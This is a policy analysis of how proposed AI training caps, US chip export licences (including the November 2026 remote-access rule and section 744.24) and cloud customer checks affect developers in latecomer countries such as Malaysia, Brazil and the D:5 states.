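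The conditional treaty is the best of these for a latecomer that wants to catch up, because it would not permanently ban any scale of training. Its weakness is that few latecomers have a safety institute. Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes for countries without one. Until those exist, a Brazilian developer above the threshold might depend on an American or British body to judge its model.

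Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead proposes concentrating frontier training in one project. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban all other frontier training in their territory, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Other countries in good standing would receive equity and other benefits, while the rest would be cut out of AI-related trade. A latecomer could probably still train a model like Apertus, which is far below the frontier. Unlike South Korea, India, Brazil and the UAE could join the project only by invitation.

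### Does a freeze lock in the ranking?

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which restates its proposal, acknowledges that AI brings benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals. Latecomers' main objection to a training cap is that it would keep them behind. The countries that already have the best models would keep them, and nobody else could build equally good ones. This advantage would last as long as the halt, which could be decades.

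The cap would be the same for everyone. In that respect the agreement is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other members. The inequality would come from what the leaders had accumulated before the agreement began, including their models and most of the world's AI chips. They would keep the chips because they need them to serve customers. The council could limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth, so a latecomer might struggle to get enough chips even for permitted uses.

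A leading company could also have the advantage of a training technique that nobody else knows when the agreement starts. A latecomer that worked out the technique independently could be breaking the research limits, even though it would only be catching up.

Supporters can reply that the cap constrains the leaders most. The largest new run would shrink 500-fold, from about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, while SK Telecom would have to cut the compute used for A.X K1 by only 2.5-fold. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks. A freeze also stops the leaders from pulling further ahead, as they otherwise do every year from any developer whose training compute stays constant.

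Whether a freeze harms a particular latecomer therefore depends on whether it would otherwise have caught up. South Korea's planned frontier model would use about sixteen times the compute of A.X K1, so the cap would deny it a real chance to close some of the gap. A country with a flat budget would probably lose little in rank and could even gain. It might still suffer in practice, because the free and cheap models it relies on would stop improving.

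The other reply is that latecomers share the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A country without a leading AI company has as much to lose from such a disaster as the United States, but it earns less from the race and has less influence over it. If its government takes the danger seriously, halting the leaders is strongly in its interest.

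That argument alone does not explain why Switzerland should stop training a model a hundredth the size of the leaders' models. Switzerland would have to stop because the leaders would have stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would take a couple of years if both countries stopped without binding anyone else. On this view, a latecomer is harmless only while others are ahead of it, so a treaty that halts the frontier cannot exempt latecomers indefinitely.

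The agreement could still give late developers more room by setting a cap of 10^25 FLOP. That would allow new models the size of Apertus and all the existing Korean ones, while still limiting runs to a fiftieth of the largest known one. But it would leave a thinner margin of safety. If algorithms improved threefold a year during the two years before the agreement took effect, a run at that cap would match one of 9 × 10^25 FLOP with the older methods. With tenfold improvement a year, it would match one of 10^27 FLOP, which is larger than any run Epoch AI knows of. Negotiators who trust the lower estimate could accept this cap, but those who fear tenfold improvement would have little reason to.

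## Chip export licences and the countries they reach

Treaties that would withhold chips from outsiders exist only as drafts, but the United States already decides which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips, through export licences run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer's owner, regardless of the size of the buyer's training run. A developer far below every compute threshold can therefore still need a licence.

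### What triggers a licence

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The older A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, and BIS has controlled it since 2022.

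Licensing is stricter for more powerful chips. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200 (BIS, 2026). It previously refused these licences by default, but now reviews applications case by case, provided the sale meets certain conditions.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In its guidance, BIS tells sellers that they need a licence to export advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some favoured partners. D:1 and D:4 have long included Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia.

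Since November 2023, a company has needed a licence, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) restates this rule. A data-centre company in Kenya would therefore need a licence if a Chinese firm owned it, but not if Kenyans did.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

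In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It exempted sales that BIS thought carried a low risk of the chips being diverted to a buyer who was not allowed them (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025).

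How easily a buyer could get an exemption depended on its country's tier. Export Compliance Daily lists 18 allies in the top tier, including South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Embargoed countries were in the bottom tier and could buy almost nothing. All other countries were in the middle tier. King & Wood Mallesons' *AI race heats up* gives Singapore, Malaysia and India as examples, and the tier also included Brazil, Switzerland and the Gulf states.

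Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. By the formula used earlier, a single 90-day training run on all of those chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap would soon have constrained India, where the cloud company Yotta is on track to own about 32,000 H100s. If Yotta had bought them all under the rule, they would have used nearly two-thirds of the national allowance.

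Small orders had their own exemption. According to Export Compliance Daily, a seller could ship up to 26.9 million TPP a year to any one buyer. That is about 1,700 H100s, which could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, twice the compute budget of SK Telecom's A.X K1. A middle-tier programme the size of A.X K1 could therefore have bought its chips without a licence.

Larger buyers could apply for a standing authorisation as a "validated end user". Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes two versions. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres in many countries, within limits on where they put their computing power. Middle-tier companies could get only a national authorisation, which had a TPP limit. An American cloud company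 could therefore build in Malaysia on better terms than a Malaysian company could, and this advantage remains under the present rule.

One part of the AI Diffusion Rule did use a compute threshold, requiring a licence to export the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes exemptions for open-weight models and for any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without any amendment. No threshold law now in force has a similar provision.

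The tiers offended governments that considered themselves close US partners. The rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier, and the European Commission objected that European buyers were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration did not formally rescind the old rule until it issued the new one in November 2026.

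For those 18 months, locally owned buyers in Malaysia or Brazil could in practice import advanced chips without a US licence. The rescission confirmed that freedom for many former middle-tier countries, including India and Switzerland, but ended it for five others. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) therefore warns that removing the worldwide framework "does not broadly lift controls".

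### The five-country licence

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Much of it concerns Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. A separate part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

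BIS's stated reason is that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", a risk it calls "unacceptable" elsewhere in the document. The requirement applies to the chips and the servers that contain them, regardless of what the buyer will use them for (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It also covers servers bought from Taiwanese or Korean manufacturers, because BIS kept an older provision that extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips that rely on US technology and to the products that contain them.

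Buyers headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, do not need the licence. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report, which includes the parties and their parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the model, TPP and number of the chips (National Law Review, 2026).

BIS decides everyone else's applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how far that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A university has no control over the last two, so its application could suffer because its country's customs service keeps poor records.

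The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. A country that can import chips without a licence today could therefore need one next year, even if it has not trained a large model.

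The table compares what a locally owned buyer faced under the two rules. The last column combines the new rule with the older country groups, using the review policies that A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review describe.

| Buyer's country | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Japan, France | Top tier | No licence needed |
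| India, Switzerland | Middle tier | No licence needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Middle tier | Licence, decided case by case |
| Saudi Arabia | Middle tier | Licence, with approval presumed |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle tier | Licence, with approval presumed; none between preapproved entities |
| China | Bottom tier | Licence, with refusal presumed for the most powerful chips |

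Saudi Arabia has needed a licence for years, but its formal position is now better than that of Singapore, which has just started to need one. A Singaporean institute buying an H200 faces case-by-case review, as a Chinese company does, although the Chinese sale must also meet the conditions BIS set in January.

A country's position can improve quickly, as the UAE's did in July 2026, when BIS (2026) moved it from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of favoured partners. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule still requires a licence for the UAE but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Neither change depended on how much compute Emirati developers use for training.

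The rule also affects countries that design their own chips. Chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has now removed some of the ways to do so for designers from the five countries. These designers generally need BIS's approval first, and Malaysia's SkyeChip may need it for a successor to its 2025 AI chip.

### Two buyers in Malaysia

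Suppose a Malaysian public programme wants to buy 1,024 H100s, the number SK Telecom first planned to use to train A.X K1. The cluster would cost $31 million to $51 million at the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip assumed earlier. Suppose also that an American cloud company wants 32,000 H100s for a data centre a few miles away.

| | Malaysian programme | American cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1,024 | 32,000 |
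| Total TPP | 16 million | 512 million |
| Possible training compute in 90 days | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Licence for the chips | Yes, case by case | No |
| Paperwork | Application, with evidence about the buyer and its plans | Monthly report by the supplier |

The programme has to wait for a licence even though it could not reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in 90 days. The American company needs no licence, and it could train a model at the threshold that California and South Korea use. Neither buyer needed a licence before November, so by the definition used throughout this dispute, the rule constrains the programme and barely affects the company.

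The exception covers only US-headquartered buyers, so a Japanese or French cloud company would be in the same position as the Malaysian programme. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, companies from all 18 allies could apply for the universal authorisation.

The programme could avoid the licence by renting chips from the American company. This may be adequate for a single training run, and the earlier estimates suggest that renting 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $3 million. But a government that wants its own cluster usually wants control of it, so that nobody abroad can raise the price or end the service. The rule makes that control harder to get, though it leaves the compute available. A joint venture with an American majority owner would not give the government that control either.

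The rule also covers transfers within a country, so buying second-hand chips does not avoid the licence requirement. A Malaysian company would need a licence to sell its used H100s to a local university.

Brazil's AI plan includes $1 billion for infrastructure and AI development. Brazil will not spend all of it on chips, but if it did, it could buy 20,000 to 33,000 of them, roughly the number needed for a 10^26 run in 90 days. Brazil needs an export licence from the first chip, but it would reach the American compute threshold only after spending the full amount.

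### How the governments responded

Malaysia has given the fullest public response and has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The day before the rule took effect, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for clarification. He said his ministry would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

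A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He played down the damage, saying that the companies running large cloud operations in Malaysia are mostly Western. If so, many of them can use the American exception, and the licence requirement will apply mainly to Malaysian and other Asian owners.

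By 1 December compliance had proved difficult. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that Johari told parliament his officials could not enforce the controls without knowing who had imported the chips, and that he asked the United States for the names. Malaysia does not license imports of AI chips, and its regulations do not require data centres to disclose their users. BIS judges Malaysian applications partly on how well the country's controls work. The monthly reports will give American officials much of the missing information about US-owned buyers.

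Malaysia had already tightened its rules, requiring a permit since July 2025 for American AI chips to leave the country. Singapore's authorities said in November that American authorities had given them limited help in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including the cloud firm Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Megaspeed has been under scrutiny over allegations that it diverted chips to China. BIS's test of a country's cooperation does not cover whether Washington cooperates in return.

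Among the other countries, Singaporean applicants should do best and Thai ones worst if BIS applies its criteria as written, whatever the merits of individual projects. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes Singapore's export controls as strong and Thailand as more exposed, because reports in May linked a Bangkok firm connected with the country's sovereign AI efforts to an alleged diversion scheme. The case against Brazil is the hardest to judge from public evidence, because most of that evidence concerns diversion in South-East Asia.

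### Do licences mostly get granted?

Defenders of the controls can say that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that Washington wants to keep chips from China and is not concerned about a Brazilian language model. In its announcement of the rule, BIS (2026) says that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The presumption of approval for groups D:1 and D:4 and the permission for the UAE's G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s support this view. If a programme gets a licence for 1,024 chips within a few weeks, it loses very little.

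There is not yet enough evidence to test this for the five countries. The rule was less than two weeks old at the start of December, and BIS does not appear to have published approval rates or waiting times under it. The G42 approval is a weak precedent, since few buyers have the Emirati government's money or its standing in Washington. Case-by-case review also counts somewhat against the optimistic view. If BIS expected to approve nearly every application from Malaysia, it could have presumed approval, as it does for Saudi Arabia.

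Even if BIS grants a licence, the delay can do harm. In the third stage of South Korea's sovereign AI competition, each team gets its chips for six months, so a six-month wait would have lasted the whole stage. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, it grows about 2.2-fold in six months. Investors may also hold back. The Straits Times reported in mid-November, before the rule appeared, that data-centre financing in Malaysia was already slowing as the sector braced for controls.

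The effect on the Malaysian economy as a whole looks modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, which assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia's economy has been growing at about 5% a year. Little can be inferred from this estimate about the effect on a national training programme, which is a tiny part of GDP.

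The concern about diversion rests on large but rough estimates. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) quotes one chip-industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were exported during a year of lax enforcement. These were mainly sales to Chinese companies' foreign operations, which is different from smuggling. People in the industry also estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers. At the 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, that half could run 390,000 to 540,000 H100s if it powered nothing else. The true number is lower because much of the capacity powers ordinary cloud services.

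A national programme that buys 1,024 chips is insignificant next to that, which seems a good reason to exempt small orders. The AI Diffusion Rule did so until BIS abolished the whole rule. But smugglers can split orders among front companies. With a limit of 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, about 118 such companies could import 200,000 chips without a licence. An exemption for small buyers therefore works only if there are reliable checks on who the buyers are.

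## Cloud customer checks and remote access to computing power

Data centres that rent out advanced chips must now identify their customers too, and latecomers are more likely to rent chips than buy them. By the earlier estimates, renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about a tenth as much as buying them, and a renter needs no import licence, building or power connection. For a Malaysian or Brazilian programme waiting for a chip licence, renting may be the only way to start on time.

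Export lawyers use "remote access" to mean using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. For years, US export controls did not cover it. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity falls outside its rules because the cloud company ships nothing to the user, and it confirmed this in 2014. A company that could not legally buy an H100 could therefore rent one abroad.

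Governments have tried to restrict what computing power some customers may rent. They have also proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would require suppliers to establish who their customers are and who owns them.

### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

The first American attempt at cloud customer checks was a response to hacking, not AI. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Hackers had been renting American servers for their attacks and disappearing before investigators could trace them. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

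In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. Because a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking, it would have had to question Americans as well. The checks would have applied to customers of any size, so a student in Accra on a free trial would have gone through the same ones as a company renting a thousand chips.

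The reporting duty was far narrower. The Biden order told Commerce to define the relevant models and, until it did, covered a training run only if it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. Among the latecomers discussed so far, only the UAE, with its approved chip purchases, comes near that scale.

Latecomers would therefore have avoided the proposal's reports on training but still faced its identity checks. Commerce took comments until April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. When Trump revoked the Biden order, he removed the basis for the reports, but his 2021 order stayed in place, so Commerce could return to the identity checks.

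### Egan and Heim's threshold for checks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed applying a compute threshold to cloud customers, adapting know-your-customer rules from banking. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. The US government would set the threshold to catch frontier development while burdening other developers as little as possible, and the threshold would change over time.

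This would exempt most latecomers from the checks as well as the reports, and a cloud company could apply it using little more than its own invoices. A customer who rents 100 H100s for 90 days can perform at most about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the provider would not need to ask who owns the company. A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a run among several providers, but this is difficult because chips working on one model need very fast connections to each other.

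Egan and Heim also argue that governments can control rented computing more precisely than chip sales. A government can limit how much a customer rents and can suspend access at any time, but it cannot easily recall a chip that a buyer already has. This gives a latecomer good reason to prefer renting under a mild rule to being refused chips, but also good reason to want its own chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

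Efforts in Congress have focused on giving BIS clearer powers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Its effect on latecomers would depend on the rules BIS wrote.

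Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsor the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. WilmerHale wrote on 18 November that the bill had not become law. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, accepts that the bill would probably make it harder for American adversaries to develop military equipment and AI, but objects that it would also limit AI development in the United States. The argument is about American companies, and developers in poorer countries have had little part in the debate.

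### What section 744.24 requires

Without waiting for Congress, BIS added section 744.24 to the export regulations in the November 2026 rule that also introduced the five-country chip licences. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. BIS reviews applications case by case.

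The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. An operator that runs a site in Malaysia and another in Indonesia as one system therefore cannot stay under the limit by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each.

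The limit appears to apply to all of a data centre's covered customers combined, since WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up the access that companies within the rule's scope receive. If a Chinese tenant already uses 700 H100s, a Zimbabwean start-up could rent only 57 more before the data centre went over the limit. A small customer may therefore lose access because of how much an unrelated large customer uses.

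Section 744.24 also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts using its chips to serve covered companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer, which needs a licence even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review notes that suppliers must warn buyers of this when they sell chips without a licence.

Data centres that already gave covered companies a "significant" volume of computing have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face future export restrictions. A&O Shearman notes that BIS has not defined "significant volume", though it may be reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies.

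The main exclusion is for commercial recommender systems, which rank products and content or suggest them to users. A Chinese video app can use a data centre abroad to decide what its viewers see next if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The computing must serve only that purpose, and the exclusion does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, so a company cannot use it to train a language model.

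### Records on customers, and customers' customers

BIS expects a chip supplier to collect information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks and to be able to show it to officials. The checks must establish whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. In practice, foreign data centres must keep ownership records, because a supplier without those records may not be able to sell. If a data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

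The rule also covers customers with no owners in those places. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation of the rule extends the licence requirement to a data centre whose customer trains or helps to train AI models for a D:5 company, or supplies models to one. A Brazilian laboratory could trigger the requirement by renting 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese phone maker.

It is less clear what "supplying" a model includes. If the laboratory published its model for anyone to download, Chinese companies could use it too. BIS may not have meant to cover that, but a cautious data centre might ask the laboratory about its release plans.

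### The limit in chips and in training time

A separate National Law Review (2026) article on the rule gives the number of chips needed to exceed the limit of 12 million TPP. An H100 has an exact TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them. It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s. Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each holding 72 chips, are also enough.

TPP measures speed, so the limit does not directly set the size of a training run. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, the peak speed of about 750 H100s. At 35% utilisation, slightly below the 40% assumed earlier, these chips would perform 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second and take 44 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

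| Training compute (FLOP) | Time at the limit | Chip rental at $1.80 an hour | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 44 days | $1.4 million | Training cap in MIRI's proposed treaty |
| 10^25 | 1.2 years | $14 million | EU systemic-risk threshold |
| 10^26 | 12 years | $143 million | Thresholds in South Korea and three American states |

At 60% utilisation, the first of these times would fall to 26 days and the last to seven years. At either rate, the control applies to clusters far too slow to reach the frontier. At 35% utilisation, matching the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest known run would take about 60 years.

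The limit is closer to the scale of national programmes. SK Telecom planned to train A.X K2 on 512 B200s, a total of 18.4 million TPP, which is about 50% above the limit. Its 1,024 H200s for A.X K1 total 16.2 million. Singapore's SEA-LION 7B, trained on 256 A100s, used about 1.3 million. If SK Telecom had been a Zimbabwean company renting abroad, it would have needed licences for both projects as planned.

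Without one, a covered company could still rent 700 H100s indefinitely, provided that the data centre's other covered customers used little. At 35% utilisation, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 47 days and 10^25 in about 16 months. Training a model with as much compute as Apertus, 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about ten and a half months. The limit therefore slows a patient developer at this scale but does not stop it, though few developers can wait that long while methods improve.

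Another restriction has no such minimum. BIS now says that a provision in force since 2023 requires a licence when a covered company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. An operator in Zambia with 100 H100s could need a licence if a Zimbabwean company rented 60 of them, although 60 H100s are less than a tenth of the new limit.

### Which developing countries are in D:5

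Country Group D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Apart from Belarus, the others are mostly poor or recovering from war:

- **Africa:** the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon, Myanmar and Syria
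- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela

These 17 countries together have about 450 million people. Cambodia was on the list for years, but the United States ended its arms embargo on the country in late 2025, and a total of 22 is consistent with Cambodia's removal from the list.

None of the 17 countries is in the group because of anything it did with AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, is there because of its wars. Its foreign minister complained at the UN about having little part in shaping standards. That complaint fits this rule rather well, since Congolese companies now face a restriction that Washington designed with China in mind.

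The new limit may have little effect on some of these countries today. Renting 750 H100s for a year costs about $12 million, and there is no sign of a Haitian or Somali developer with plans on that scale. Iraq and Venezuela have oil revenue and could pay that much. American sanctions already keep many cloud companies away from Cuba, Iran and North Korea, so the limit changes little there.

National Law Review's hardware article notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. A Zimbabwean company not subject to sanctions could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a section 744.24 licence. If it rented the same chips in Johannesburg, the data centre would need a licence, even if an American company ran it.

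### Refusal, identity checks and dependence

The rule can burden latecomers in three quite different ways. Take several African customers that want to rent chips from a data centre in Japan with no other covered customers:

| Customer | Chips | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Zambian-owned company | 1,000 H100s | No, but it has to show who owns it |
| Zambian-owned company training a model for a Zimbabwean bank | 1,000 H100s | Yes, on BIS's reading |
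| Zambian subsidiary of a Chinese group | 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| Zimbabwean-owned company | 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| Zimbabwean-owned company | 700 H100s | No, unless it uses more than half of the data centre's computing |

Refusal is the heaviest burden but affects the fewest customers. They are companies from D:5 countries, their subsidiaries and developers that work for either. BIS may grant some licences, but the Japanese operator has to apply and may prefer a customer that does not need one. It is not obvious whether a public university in Zimbabwe counts as a "company", which matters because universities are the most likely developers in several D:5 countries.

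A data centre that wants to buy more chips must check the identity of everyone who rents from it. A company with two local founders may be able to prove its ownership in an afternoon. A Kenyan start-up with a Chinese phone maker among its investors needs longer, because the check covers indirect ownership and control. If the start-up rents from a Japanese operator, that operator must also be ready to give its chip supplier information about its customers, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can then request. The US government may therefore learn of the start-up's rental contract even though it has no complaint against the company. These checks and disclosures do not prevent the start-up from training a model.

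Even customers who pass every check depend on a foreign regulator. The list of D:5 countries follows American foreign policy, which can change quickly. BIS added Nicaragua in March 2024, so a Nicaraguan company that could rent freely in 2023 is now a covered company. BIS can also notify individual suppliers that particular sales need a licence. When BIS announced the November rule, it attributed the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule. If different officials prevail in such disputes, the controls could loosen or tighten.

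This dependence is worse for developers that rent computing power than for those that own it, because renters can lose access partway through a training run.

### The security case

The security argument is that controls on sales raise a Chinese company's costs but don't deny it computing power if it can rent H100s in a neighbouring country instead of buying them. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek used cloud services and third parties to access Nvidia's A100s after American controls made them hard to buy.

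The practice grew after Washington tightened its chip rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's hardware article, which attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the new rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years.

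Even the low limit makes sense if the purpose is to slow a capable rival, because a threshold designed for frontier safety would be much too high. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which 750 H100s could perform in about five and a half months at 35% utilisation. A limit set at the scale of the largest known runs would have let a Chinese company train several such models a year on rented chips.

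BIS had already moved in this direction in May 2025, when it warned that supplying cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers was a red flag for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased H200 sales to China, requires the buyer's customer checks to guard against unauthorised remote access. The combination is a little awkward, because a Chinese company may get permission to own an H200 while a data centre in Johannesburg may need permission before it lets Congolese developers use more than a certain number of them.

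None of this explains why the rule has to cover Haiti. Coverage under section 744.24 is based on a company's ultimate parent, so a Chinese subsidiary in Haiti would be covered even if Haiti were not on the list. This weakens the usual argument that exempting small countries would give Chinese companies somewhere to set up a front. Spin-offs and companies with hidden owners are harder to catch, but the ownership checks are meant to find them wherever they are. BIS could probably limit the list to China and a few other states without making the rule much less effective. It seems to have used the D:5 country group because the group already existed and earlier chip controls relied on it.

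### The dispute over legal authority

BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. Critics question this because the agency said for 17 years that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed a change in the law, but Congress has not made that change.

The agency's position depends on treating the rule as a control on chips. Under section 744.24, the licence is for exporting or transferring hardware, and a change in who uses a chip counts as a transfer. This argument is fairly convincing when a supplier sells new chips, since export law has long considered what a buyer will do with a product. It is weaker for a Malaysian operator that bought its chips legally in 2024 and now wants to rent them to someone else, because the chips stay where they are and both parties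 may be non-American. WilmerHale notes that for operators already serving covered companies, the rule does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

BIS's claims about the past are even more contentious. The 2023 provision restricts chip exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another covered country. BIS now says this phrase always covered data centres whose main remote user was such an entity, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier deployments contestable. Under BIS's reading, a data centre operator that relied on the 2009 opinion and rented most of its chips to a Chinese company could have been breaking the law for three years.

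Courts may never settle whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access. Congress exempted most of BIS's decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, and an operator in Johor would risk its supply of Nvidia chips by suing. The legal doubt doesn't protect a latecomer if its supplier obeys the rule anyway. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of that doubt by giving BIS the power explicitly.

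### What cloud providers are likely to do

Cloud companies objected to customer checks well before the November rule. Industry groups responded to the 2024 proposal by arguing that collecting identity documents from every foreign customer would be expensive, raise privacy concerns, and send business to competitors outside the United States. Section 744.24 reduces the problem of lost business for American companies, since a Malaysian or French data centre that wants Nvidia chips faces the same checks.

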